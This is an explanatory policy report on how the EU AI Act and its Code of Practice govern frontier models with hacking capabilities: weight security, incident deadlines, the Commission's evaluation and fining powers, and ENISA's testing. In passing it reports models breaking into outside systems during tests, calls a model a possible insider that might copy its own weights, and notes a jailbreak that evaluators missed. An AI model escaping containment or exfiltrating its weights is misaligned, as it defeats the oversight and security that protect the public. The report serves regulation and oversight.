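"Cybersecurity" refers to two different duties in these rules. A company must limit the attacks that people can carry out with the model, or that the model might carry out itself, and it must stop people from stealing the model. A company can do well at one and badly at the other. For example, it might guard the weights perfectly while selling access to a model that writes exploits for anyone.

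The Code has separate rules on the theft of model weights. Signatories must defend their weights against at least insiders and a criminal team roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and their own attack infrastructure, but no existing access. Insiders include the model itself, which might try to copy its weights elsewhere. The Code's measures include a register of every device that holds the weights, strong encryption, background checks on staff and isolated environments for running models. Companies can use alternatives that achieve the same aims.

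The description of the criminal team doesn't cover a foreign intelligence service, which could have far more money and time. Under the Code, companies should also plan for "other expected threat actors", so they have to decide whether to include intelligence services. The developer of a model as capable as Mythos 5 would struggle to justify leaving them out.

Theft would also undo much of the work to prevent misuse. Classifiers are separate from the model's weights, so a thief who copied the weights could run the model without the classifiers.

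The duty to prevent theft doesn't apply once a company publishes the weights, or while the model is less capable than some open-weight model. A thief would gain little in either case. But if open-weight models trail frontier models by as little in other abilities as they do in hacking, the Code could stop requiring this protection for a frontier model within about half a year. The duty to limit misuse still applies.

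### Reporting incidents

The Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code sets deadlines for doing so. The deadlines run from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start them.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
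| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The first report goes to the AI Office and, where relevant, to national authorities. It describes the harm, the events that led to it and the company's response. The company sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then a final report within 60 days.

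This is stricter than California's law, whose clause on stolen weights applies only if someone dies or is injured as a result.

The Code also applies more clearly to the break-in at Hugging Face, since it covers cyberattacks that a model carries out. But if the models involved weren't yet on the EU market, OpenAI could argue that the Act's exclusion for research applied. The AI Office could reply that signatories to the Code agree to report incidents throughout a model's life, including its development.

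### Models with until August 2027

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The AI Office promised that for the first year it would treat signatories who hadn't yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules with fines.

Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. In July 2025, the Code's drafters named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market, so all three get the extension. The extension does little harm to cybersecurity, because the models that caused alarm in 2026 came too late to qualify.

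### "Must be evaluated"

In announcing its plan on AI and cybersecurity in July 2026, the European Commission wrote that under the Act advanced models "must be evaluated" before they reach the EU market (*Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). It made the same claim in an accompanying article, *New EU plan to address the risks and opportunities of advanced AI* (2026). The Commission did not specify in either text who evaluates the models, and a reader could easily assume that a government laboratory does.

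The law makes the developer responsible for evaluating its model. Under Recital 114 of the Act, providers should perform the evaluations, "in particular" before a model first goes on the market, and can use "internal or independent external testing" as appropriate. The Act therefore allows a company to test its own model. The Code makes outside evaluation the normal practice, but only for companies that sign it.

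The Commission's claim about timing is mostly right, though its legal basis is less direct than the claim suggests. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties by themselves, and the Commission's list of the Article 55 duties gives no date for the evaluation. Signatories have clearly agreed to do a full assessment before launch. A company that hadn't signed could dispute the timing but would probably fail, because its duties begin when the model crosses the compute threshold, normally before launch.

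Under these rules, once the developer has notified the Commission, sent its framework and delivered the model report, it can start selling without waiting for a response. A drug maker, by contrast, can't sell a new medicine in the EU until a regulator has authorised it. The AI Office can use its enforcement powers against a dangerous model, but this isn't automatic and the Office would have to decide to act.

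### Is self-assessment enough?

Before the Code was final, the European think tank interface argued in its *Position Statement* that the Code should require third-party assessment by default. Companies would be exempt only if they couldn't find a qualified assessor in a four-week search. A developer assessing its own model has a strong reason to find the risk acceptable if it has spent heavily and wants to launch ahead of its competitors, and officials who see only the developer's own tests may not notice if a test is poor.

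The final Code comes close to what interface wanted, since its 20 business days equal four weeks. It adds the exception for similarly safe models, which seems reasonable because repeatedly testing a weaker model would use up scarce outside experts. But interface also wanted the AI Office to accredit evaluators. The Code has no such scheme, so each company decides who is qualified and explains its choice in the model report. An evaluator that depends on developers for future work may hesitate to challenge them, even if it has no formal ties to the company that hired it.

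The Commission doesn't appear to have answered the criticism of self-assessment directly. Its closest reply was a promise in the July plan to strengthen third-party assessment with an EU evaluation capacity, due to start work in 2027. The Commission thereby concedes part of the criticism, since it would have less need for its own evaluators if it thought company reports were sufficient.

Self-assessment still has advantages. The developer knows its model best and can test it for months, while an outsider may get only a few weeks. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, judged that the chapter's minimum standard goes far beyond what the industry was doing. A written report also lets officials hold a company to its claims. For example, if Anthropic told the AI Office that its classifiers blocked a certain kind of request, officials could later check whether they did.

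Experience in the United States supports combining the two. CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent is a good argument for outside testing. But outsiders tested Fable 5's safeguards before its release and missed a jailbreak that Amazon's researchers later found. The Code's requirement to keep giving outsiders access after launch may be more useful for finding that kind of flaw than another week of testing before launch.

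## What can the European Commission enforce?

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from the provider of a general-purpose AI model, test the model, order changes to it or take it off the EU market, and fine a provider that breaks the rules. By early December it had publicly used only its power to demand information.

The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, does most of the work, and the Commission takes the formal decisions. The rules are in *Article 90*, *Article 91*, *Article 92* and *Article 93*, which the European Commission has published online, and Article 101 covers fines. Before some steps, officials must inform or consult the AI Board, which represents the member states but has no veto.

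| Article | Power | Trigger | What must come first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | Scientific panel alerts the AI Office | The panel suspects a concrete risk at EU level, or thinks a model belongs in the systemic-risk category | A reasoned alert; the Commission informs the Board before acting on it |
| 91 | Demand documents and information | Officials need them to assess compliance | Nothing |
| 92 | Evaluate the model | The information is insufficient, or officials are investigating a systemic risk | Consulting the Board |
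| 93 | Require changes, restriction, withdrawal or recall | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" | A hearing, unless the matter is urgent; for mitigation measures, also an evaluation |
| 101 | Fine the provider | The provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently | Preliminary findings and at least 21 days to reply |

Officials can skip steps in the sequence. For example, they can send questions without an alert and start a fining case without testing anything first.

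### Alerts and questions

The Commission appointed the scientific panel's 60 independent experts for two-year terms, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026). If some of them noticed that a model trained with relatively little computing power was writing exploits as well as the best frontier models, they could send the AI Office a "qualified alert" with the facts and their reasons. The Commission could then investigate, but Article 90 doesn't require it to.

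The AI Office can also learn of problems through a confidential tool for whistleblowers and a separate channel for companies that build products on someone else's model, both announced in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

Under Article 91, the Commission can request any document that the Act requires a provider to keep, and any other information it needs to judge whether the provider has complied. In a cyber case, this could include the full records of a model's attempts on a cyber range. The AI Office otherwise gets only a few samples of these records. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the possible fines. A provider's lawyers can answer on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible if the answer is incomplete or misleading.

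These powers are less intrusive than some press accounts suggest. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the Commission reserves the right to interview companies' staff. But according to Mondaq, the power to conduct interviews and inspect premises comes from a different provision, Article 75a, which covers AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot. The AI Office could therefore use this power in a case about ChatGPT. It's much less clear that it could do so for a model a company is still testing internally, since Articles 90 to 93 mention neither interviews nor inspections.

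### Testing a model under Article 92

The AI Office can evaluate a model to check compliance only if the provider's information has proved insufficient. When investigating a systemic risk, it can test the model without meeting that condition. In both cases, it may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about the provider's own tests and safeguards.

The Act mentions access to source code and to an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to a model. An API alone gives a tester little more access than a paying customer has. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, officials can also ask for access to the model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts it, and for every level of access that the provider's employees have. They can inspect and change the state of the system while they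 interact with the model.

Providers must also make sure that no technical constraint materially impedes the evaluation. A classifier that blocks every request for an exploit would be such a constraint, so the Commission could probably insist on a version of the model without it. Developers normally give UK AISI and CAISI such versions voluntarily.

The Commission can make a provider turn off logging of the testers' activity to the extent needed to protect the test's confidentiality and integrity. This prevents the developer from seeing the test questions and training its next model on them. However, the developer could also no longer see if a model had started attacking something outside the test, so the Commission's testers would need to watch their runs in real time, as UK AISI now does.

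The provider can ask for a longer deadline, and can object in writing if it thinks an outside expert lacks independence or competence. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses access altogether.

### Changing or removing a model

Article 93 refers to "requesting" measures, but a provider that ignores the request also risks a fine. The Commission can request mitigation, such as stronger classifiers, only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk at EU level. The separate clause that lets it restrict, withdraw or recall a model has no such condition, even though these measures are more severe.

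Under a literal reading of the law, the Commission needs more evidence to require a better classifier than to have the whole model removed. This is unlikely to hold in practice, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate. A court would ask why the Commission had a model removed without first finding out whether a better classifier would have been enough.

In a cyber case, the evaluation would probably have to cover both the model's capabilities and its safeguards. If testers showed that a model could take over a simulated network with its classifiers off, the provider could answer that nobody outside the company can use the model without them. Officials would also need to show that an attacker could realistically get past the classifiers or steal the weights.

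Many cases may end with commitments that the provider offers during a structured dialogue. The Commission can make these commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. It could reopen the case if the provider broke them. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this process to EU competition law, in which companies often settle an investigation by promising to change their behaviour. Binding commitments are firmer than those in Anthropic's June settlement with the US Commerce Department, which were voluntary.

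*Article 94* gives providers the procedural rights in an EU regulation on product safety checks. Authorities must normally give a provider at least ten working days to respond before they impose a measure. They must also give exact reasons for the measure and explain how to challenge it. By contrast, Anthropic cut off its customers a few hours after receiving US Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter.

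### Can the Commission block a launch?

Under Article 5(3) of its July procedural regulation, the Commission claims the power to order interim measures before it opens a case if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or certain other public interests. These measures include preventing a model from being made available on the market, even though the EU has no system of approval before sale.

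The Commission can use that power only when a developer appears to have breached the Act. It couldn't use it against a model just for being very good at hacking if the developer had complied. But the Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks, so a highly capable model with weak safeguards would often put its developer in apparent breach.

Timing is a bigger obstacle, because signatories to the Code of Practice do not have to deliver a model report until the day of launch, and sometimes later. Unless a whistleblower or the developer warned the AI Office, officials would have little evidence of a breach before the model went on sale.

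A provider could also challenge the legal basis for interim measures. The Commission adopted the regulation under Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the Act, which let it set the details of evaluations and fining proceedings. Articles 90 to 94 do not mention interim measures, so a provider could argue that the Commission gave itself a new power and presented it as procedure. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, and that the product-safety rules already let authorities skip the prior hearing in urgent cases. That reply seems reasonable, but no court appears to have considered it.

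An order under these rules would cover only the EU market. A criminal outside the EU could still buy access to the model and use it to attack a hospital in Lyon.

### Working out the fine

The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a turnover of T, the ceiling is

max(0.03 × T, €15 million).

The maximum fine is €15 million for companies with a turnover of up to €500 million, and 3% of turnover for larger ones. A company with a turnover of €50 million could therefore owe 30% of it, and one with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million. Christoph calculates that Alphabet, Google's parent company, could owe more than €9 billion. By comparison, California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

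Because the maximum fine is based on the previous year's turnover, it is a smaller share of a fast-growing developer's current revenue. If revenue triples in a year, the maximum fine equals 1% of current revenue. A withdrawal from the EU market could cost more. A company that makes a fifth of its sales in the EU would lose 3% of its annual turnover after about eight weeks off that market.

Sources disagree about the maximum fine for failing to answer an information request or refusing access to a model. Mondaq applies the full 3% of turnover or €15 million. Article 101, as the EU adopted it in 2024, supports Mondaq because it lists these failures alongside other breaches under a single ceiling. Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% or €7.5 million, but those figures belong to Article 99, which deals with misleading information about AI systems. The 7% figure often seen in news reports applies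 to banned practices, such as the AI "nudification" apps outlawed in December, and not to the duties of model providers.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings. The company gets at least 21 days to respond, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. It can see the documents the findings mention, with other people's secrets removed, but normally only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can read the full file. If the Commission imposes a fine, the company can challenge it in the EU's courts.

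The Commission has five years from a violation to impose a fine. Each request for information or access restarts the five-year period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court. Officials can therefore wait for good evidence, at least about conduct that has already ended, but the deadline does not speed up a case about a model that attackers can use now.

### The first information requests

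The AI Office used its Article 91 power to request information within a month of gaining that power. Mondaq dates the first requests to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Neither account explains the difference. Mätzler's firm represents providers in dealings with the AI Office, so he may have seen the letters.

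By Mondaq's account there were two sets of requests:

| | Safety and security | Copyright and training data |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | Developers of some of the most advanced models; the Commission gave no number | More than 30 companies |
| Why these companies | Not fully explained | They had not published a detailed summary of their training data or taken part in informal talks on compliance |
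| Questions | Security, outside evaluation, and monitoring of models after release | Copyright compliance and training data |

Press reports often merge the Commission's copyright and security questions. dpa (2026), the German news agency, reported that requests to more than 30 AI companies covered both. If Mondaq is right, that number applies only to the copyright questions, and nobody outside the Commission knows how many companies had to answer the security questions. Mätzler, however, writes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55, which could mean that some companies got both sets.

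The Commission's security questions included whether companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) adds that the Commission did not send the requests to every provider, because it had already been in close dialogue with some.

The letters were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a recipient into thinking a reply was optional. When the AI Office supervises AI systems, a company may ignore a "simple" request, and only a formal decision obliges it to answer. Article 91, which covers models, makes no such distinction and requires the provider to supply the information.

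The Commission did not name any recipients at first. On 9 October its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, told dpa and its partner agencies that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among them. She also said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. That is stricter than the Act, which allows a company to sell a dangerous model if its safeguards reduce the risk enough.

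### Questions about the July incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic had already been talking to the Commission about the incidents in which their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests, Foo reported for Reuters on 31 July in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The version in The Indian Express quotes an official as saying that both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before they became public. The official left open whether a formal follow-up would be necessary.

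In mid-October, Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the EU was investigating both companies. According to Constantin’s *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), Euronews also reported that the companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office had found insufficient. Constantin notes that her outlet had not verified the report.

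The word "investigating" probably overstated how far the Commission had gone. On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second round of questions, this time specifically about incidents. According to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*, the office asked how many incidents there had been, what had happened in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed afterwards. When Virkkunen described the new questions to Portuguese journalists three days later, she spoke of investigations as something the Commission could still open.

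She also complained that the Commission had incomplete information. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she confirmed that the companies had reported incidents, but said that officials had sometimes learned of cases from the press. She suspected that companies didn't always know what their own agents were doing. This is a serious limit on Article 91, because a binding request can only obtain information that the company has noticed and recorded.

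The Commission's power to punish a company over these incidents is also uncertain. Constantin reports that lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers testing. OpenAI's case may be harder to exempt because one of the models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company put on general sale on 9 July. Once a model is on the market, its provider has to assess and reduce its risks, and an escape during an internal test could be evidence that the provider had done this badly. This argument would be much weaker for a model that no customer had used.

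### Four months without a formal case

As of early December 2026, no evaluation, formal proceeding, restriction or fine under these powers appears to be public. On 2 December, the Commission made requests to Google, Apple and Meta about nudification apps, but it did so under a different law, the Digital Services Act (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026).

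A fine on a leading developer would almost certainly become public, but an evaluation might not, because Article 92 doesn't require the AI Office to announce one. However, according to Virkkunen, officials were still analysing the first answers in November, and they can evaluate a provider's compliance only after finding its answers insufficient.

Four months is a short time by the Commission's standards. Christoph compares the AI Office's enforcement with that of the Digital Services Act, whose main duties for very large online platforms began in August 2023. The Commission opened a case against X within months, then others against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta, but none of these led to a fine in the first year. At a similar pace, the AI Office would open its first formal case about now and issue its first fine much later. It may be slower, because the officials who enforce the Digital Services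 Act had a larger staff and years of experience from competition cases.

Commission investigations move at a pace better suited to disputes over documentation than to cyber threats. Open-weight models are months behind the best closed ones, so by the end of a year-long investigation, anyone could already be able to download a model as capable as the one under investigation.

### How many people work on AI safety?

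The published figures for the AI Office's staff look contradictory, mostly because they count different things:

| Figure | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 140 | June 2026 | The whole AI Office |
| More than 40 | June 2026 | Its AI safety unit |
| 36 | 28 July 2026 | The unit with the new powers, which the same report calls the evaluation unit |
| 38 | 31 July 2026 | Additional staff to monitor AI companies |

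The first two figures come from Virkkunen's answer to a member of the European Parliament, reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). Virkkunen said most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The figure of 36 comes from *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Stan and Virkkunen are probably describing the same unit, and a few departures or a different way of counting would explain the gap, though no source confirms this.

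The 38 people in McNeil's report are additional staff, so that figure doesn't conflict with the other two. He doesn't say how many will join the safety unit or when they will start. If all 38 joined, the unit would have nearly 80 people. Christoph cites a report by Pour Demain, a think tank, that recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. On the June figures, the AI Office had about a quarter of that.

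The AI Office's workload is also growing. The amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026 gave it sole supervision of AI systems whose provider also makes the underlying model, and of those built into very large online platforms. Testing models for offensive cyber capabilities could have to compete for staff and money with cases about chatbots and search engines.

### Do outside experts solve the problem?

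Christoph calls the AI Office significantly underresourced and thinks qualified independent evaluators are even scarcer. The small office has at least used its power to request information, questioning more than 30 companies in its first month. More than two months later, it was still reviewing the first answers, which may reflect careful reading or a shortage of staff.

A shortage of technical staff would affect evaluations most, and mitigation orders depend on them. To address this, the Act lets the Commission hire evaluators by appointing members of the scientific panel directly, choosing people from a standing list after a public call, or using ordinary procurement. The Commission has also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser, and his work includes testing and evaluation.

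Experts who are both skilled and independent are hard to find. Most people who know how to attack a frontier model work for developers or for firms that developers pay. When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider any contract the expert has had with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify the expert, but appointing a private testing firm with several large developers as clients would be hard to defend if the provider under evaluation objected. Academics are more independent, but few have built a cyber range.

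Experts also have to protect what they receive. A university laboratory that held a frontier model's weights would be an attractive target for the criminals and foreign intelligence services the rules are meant to guard against. The Commission could reduce this risk by having experts work on the developer's own infrastructure, with logging turned off. Experts could also save months by rerunning the developer's tests with materials demanded under Article 91, but any flaws in the design of those tests would affect their results too.

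When the AI Office hires testers, officials still have to choose what to test, judge whether the result justifies an order, and defend that order in court. A unit of about 40 people, most of them technical, could probably manage one or two serious outside evaluations at a time. That would be enough to make the threat of testing credible to a provider whose answers looked evasive. But the unit couldn't check every new frontier model, so the AI Office will have to rely on developers' reports for most of them.

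The Commission also plans to give more of its limited staff time to companies that didn't sign the Code of Practice, of which Meta is the best known. According to Christoph, the Commission says in its guidelines that it will trust signatories more and ask the others more questions. This is a reasonable way to ration attention, but signing is a poor guide to cyber risk, because the models that broke into other organisations' systems came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed.

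## Which European bodies can test the models?

The AI Office has the legal power to test a frontier model, but it doesn't appear to have used that power yet. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has no such power, but it has been testing leading American models since September 2026 because their developers agreed to provide them. Other European bodies study the models or advise defenders.

| Body | Work on frontier models | Power to compel access |
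|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Supervises developers and can hire outside testers | Yes, through the Commission |
| ENISA | Tests American, Chinese and French models | No |
| Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service | Compares models for research | No |
| CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions | Warns and advises the institutions | No |
| National cybersecurity agencies | Warn and advise organisations in their own countries | No, because the AI Act reserves this power for the Commission |

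### ENISA's mandate

The EU set up ENISA in 2004 and strengthened it with the Cybersecurity Act of 2019. ENISA says it contributes to EU policy, supports cooperation with member states and helps make products more trustworthy through certification schemes. These tasks give it good reasons to study what AI models can do to computer systems, but they don't allow it to order a developer to provide a model or to fine one that refuses. The recommendations it issued in July are advisory.

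ENISA receives some information by law. Since 11 September, manufacturers of software and connected devices have had to report severe incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting (Help Net Security, *EU cyber scores look healthy*, 2026). The reports go through a platform that ENISA runs under the Cyber Resilience Act. If criminals used an AI model to find and exploit a flaw in a router, the router's maker would have to report the flaw. But the maker often couldn't know which model had found it, so ENISA will learn little about particular models from the reports.

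Handling these reports could also take up staff time that ENISA needs for testing. In July the agency warned that it might need more capacity to handle a large wave of new vulnerabilities. One company told ENISA that it had catalogued about 80 vulnerabilities in the first quarter of 2025 and close to 500 in the first quarter of 2026, then about 500 a day when it used frontier AI tools. ENISA doesn't name the company or specify how long that rate lasted, but even a few weeks at that rate would be a lot of work for whoever checks the reports.

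### Waiting for Mythos

OpenAI was quicker than Anthropic to offer the EU access. In May it offered a version of GPT-5.5 for cybersecurity work, while the Commission was still trying to get access to Mythos. That month, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to the Commission's Henna Virkkunen calling for ENISA to be given access, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. A parliamentary committee also invited Anthropic to a public hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice.

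| Date in 2026 | Access for the EU |
|---|---|
| May | OpenAI offers its GPT-5.5 cyber model |
| Late May | Anthropic proposes giving ENISA access to Mythos |
| June | Anthropic agrees in principle |
| 12 to 30 June | US export controls bar foreigners from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 |
| 3 September | OpenAI begins releasing GPT-6 Astra; ENISA gets access within about a week |
| 10 September | The Commission confirms that ENISA is testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra |
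| October | ENISA confirms tests of Chinese and French models |

Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that the two sides spent months negotiating what the access would cover. The article cites Bloomberg for the start of the talks. After the US export controls ended, Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organisations. It is unclear whether Anthropic or the US government wanted that restriction.

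Press reports put the delay at three or five months, depending on which release they count from. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) counts from June, when selected partners received Mythos 5. The Next Web counts from April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Counting from June, ENISA waited about 93 days, and the export controls were in force for only 18 of them. The controls may have slowed the talks for longer, since Anthropic promised the US government on 30 June to work with officials on protocols for these models. But the controls alone can't explain why Europe was still waiting in late August.

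By September, Anthropic had a newer model, Mythos 5.1. The Commission's spokesperson said ENISA did not have it. Anthropic had also kept it out of UK AISI's pre-release testing.

Late access is much less useful to defenders. ENISA waited five months for access after Mythos Preview. The best open-weight models are an estimated 4 to 6 months behind the frontier, so criminals might get a comparable model for free in about the same time. ENISA's July paper estimates the gap at 9 to 12 months. On either estimate, ENISA lost a large part of the time that early access is supposed to give defenders.

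### What is ENISA testing?

The Commission has confirmed the tests but disclosed very little about them. ENISA's work on Mistral, France's leading AI developer, gives the best indication of its interests. A spokesperson said the agency was particularly interested in whether Mistral's models could identify, fix and exploit vulnerabilities, according to ECO's *União Europeia testa potencial de hacking da francesa Mistral* (2026).

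ENISA's executive director, Juhan Lepassaar, told Politico that the agency is also testing a couple of Chinese open-weight models. Stanciuc (2026), in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*, relays his comments and adds that ENISA has access to advanced models from Google as well as Anthropic and OpenAI.

Neither the Commission nor Anthropic has disclosed which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA received, as The Next Web points out. Glasswing partners got a version without the cyber safeguards. If ENISA's version has them, a low score might mean only that a classifier blocked the requests.

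"Testing" could also mean several things. ENISA might be running the models on a cyber range, as UK AISI does, which would measure how dangerous a model is to a network. Or it might be using them to scan software and checking how many of the reported flaws are real, which would mostly measure how useful a model is to a security team.

It is also unclear who receives the results. The AI Office could use a worrying result to help justify its own evaluation, but only if ENISA shares the result, and Anthropic's terms may restrict sharing.

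As of early December, ENISA doesn't appear to have published findings from any of these tests. Its 2026 assessment of EU cybersecurity, released in November, kept the threat level at "substantial". According to Help Net Security, the rating doesn't yet account for AI because ENISA is still evaluating its effects. The assessment covers the two years to July 2026, before ENISA had Mythos 5, so the unchanged rating isn't evidence that the tests found nothing serious.

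UK AISI, by contrast, published results on Mythos Preview in the month Anthropic announced it. ENISA may have good reasons to wait, especially if its tests have found unpatched flaws, but published results would help European officials who now have to rely largely on developers' own claims. Virkkunen has noted that a company can use claims about a dangerous system as marketing, according to Таралеж's *ЕС търси информация от OpenAI и Antropik за скорошни кибератаки*.

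### Defence and supervision

ENISA can use Mythos 5 only for defence, according to Techzine. A supervisor needs different things from a developer than a defender does.

If ENISA wanted to protect the software that runs power stations, it would need a model that can search the code, show which flaws an attacker could exploit and suggest patches, preferably with the cyber safeguards off. ENISA would not need to know how the public product responds to a criminal, but an official supervising Anthropic would. The official would want testers to try to jailbreak Fable 5, and would compare the results with Anthropic's claims in its report to the AI Office.

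The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 7 July, makes the same distinction. Testing for defence examines whether a model is suitable for a particular security task. Evaluation under the AI Act examines the risks a model creates and whether the developer's safeguards reduce them. The Commission says the two require different skills and resources.

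One test can still help both to fix software and to assess a model. If ENISA found that Mythos 5 could take over a widely used router, the router's maker could fix the flaw and the AI Office would learn something about the model's capability. But the result wouldn't show whether Fable 5's classifiers would stop a criminal from doing the same, and an agreement limited to defence might not let ENISA try to bypass them.

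The Commission attributed ENISA's access to "constructive collaboration with Anthropic", which suggests that ENISA didn't get it through a legal power. The Next Web therefore goes too far when it presents ENISA's tests as one of the first examples of the AI Act working as intended. It also mistakenly calls ENISA a regulator and places the power to examine models in Article 55 rather than Article 92.

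The JRC is comparing models from China, the United States and Europe, but this research isn't supervision either. It runs the Chinese models on its own secure computers and did not ask their developers for special access. A Commission official told Politico that safety and security were not the main focus. LB.ua's *У Європі дослідники з кібербезпеки тестують китайські моделі штучного інтелекту* (2026) adds that the JRC is also looking at how scientists could use the models.

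### CERT-EU and the national agencies

CERT-EU published advice on 21 April, two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It warned, in a passage that ENISA quotes, that the latest models are particularly dangerous because they can combine separate flaws into a working attack, which used to require deep specialist knowledge. Security teams can therefore no longer dismiss a minor flaw just because it is harmless on its own.

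The European Commission, one of the institutions that CERT-EU protects, was recently the target of an AI-assisted cyberattack, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. ECO reports, citing a document that Politico obtained, that the Commission's IT department plans to use automatic defences in specific high-risk situations, with human oversight. One worry is that an attack outside working hours could spread between systems or extract large amounts of data before staff could intervene.

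National agencies have issued their own warnings, which are useful to defenders but don't measure what any model can do. ENISA collected some of them in its July paper. The Dutch cybersecurity centre argued that defenders can no longer count on a quiet period after someone discovers a flaw, because an AI agent can quickly turn the discovery into an exploit. Ireland's centre told organisations to check what equipment they own and which parts no longer receive updates. Belgium's pointed out that the EU is especially vulnerable to disruption because it has many small companies in closely connected supply chains.

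The national cybersecurity agencies of Germany (BSI) and France (ANSSI) jointly published recommendations on AI coding assistants in 2024. These cover the safe use of such tools and don't address a model's ability to attack. In 2025, France announced INESIA, an AI evaluation institute that brings together ANSSI, the national testing laboratory LNE and other public bodies. Such national expertise could matter a great deal to the EU, since the Commission wants to build its own evaluation capacity partly on what member states already know.

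### The July Action Plan

Three measures in the Commission's Action Plan concern access to models or testing:

| Measure | Due | Main purpose | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU evaluation capacity | 2027 | Supervision | Not yet due |
| Blueprint for structured access | Last quarter of 2026 | Defence | No published version apparent |
| Secure testing platform | Last quarter of 2026 | Defence | ENISA and the JRC were building it in October |

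The Commission acknowledges that most of the leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU, and it plans a call to establish a European one. The new evaluator would have to cover cybersecurity. It could serve as the independent outside evaluator that the Code of Practice requires, and the developer would then have to send the evaluator's report to the AI Office. But the evaluator would not certify models, so a good result would not prove that a model complied with the AI Act.

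The new body would help both developers and the officials who supervise them. The plan doesn't specify who would pay for each evaluation. If developers pay, the body may have the same incentive as a private firm to avoid upsetting its clients. Public funding would reduce that problem, but the EU would then have to compete with AI companies' salaries to recruit testers.

The Commission also promises to propose criteria for outside evaluators under the Code. These would be a step towards the accreditation that interface, a think tank, wanted.

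The AI Office has separately arranged for more technical help. ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* describes a consortium of the consulting firms Capgemini and Wavestone and the French laboratory LNE. Capgemini will model the risks of cyber offence, develop evaluation tools and carry out technical assessments at the AI Office's request. This could ease the AI Office's shortage of testers well before the end of 2027. But Capgemini also earns money by helping clients adopt AI, so officials would need to check its business ties to any developer whose model it evaluates.

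ITPro suggests that the consortium could be a first step towards compulsory technical audits before a model's release. That is speculation, because hiring people who can audit models doesn't legally require developers to undergo audits.

The blueprint will be guidance on how developers can give European organisations access to models with advanced cyber capabilities. It is supposed to set criteria for different applicants, such as public authorities, operators of critical infrastructure and researchers, and security conditions to keep access from creating new dangers. It should also encourage developers to tell the EU early about planned programmes like Project Glasswing. If it works, a Portuguese water company, for example, would know whom to ask for access and what it must prove to qualify. But the blueprint will impose no new obligations, so a developer could still refuse the company access.

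The testing platform will let organisations in fields such as energy, finance and health try AI tools on simulated networks without endangering real ones. ENISA will control access and combine the results. According to the Action Plan, participants will use their own access keys for the models, pay their own costs and choose their own methods. A hospital without access to Mythos 5 therefore won't get it by joining. Participants' results may be hard to compare, since each can use different tools and budgets.

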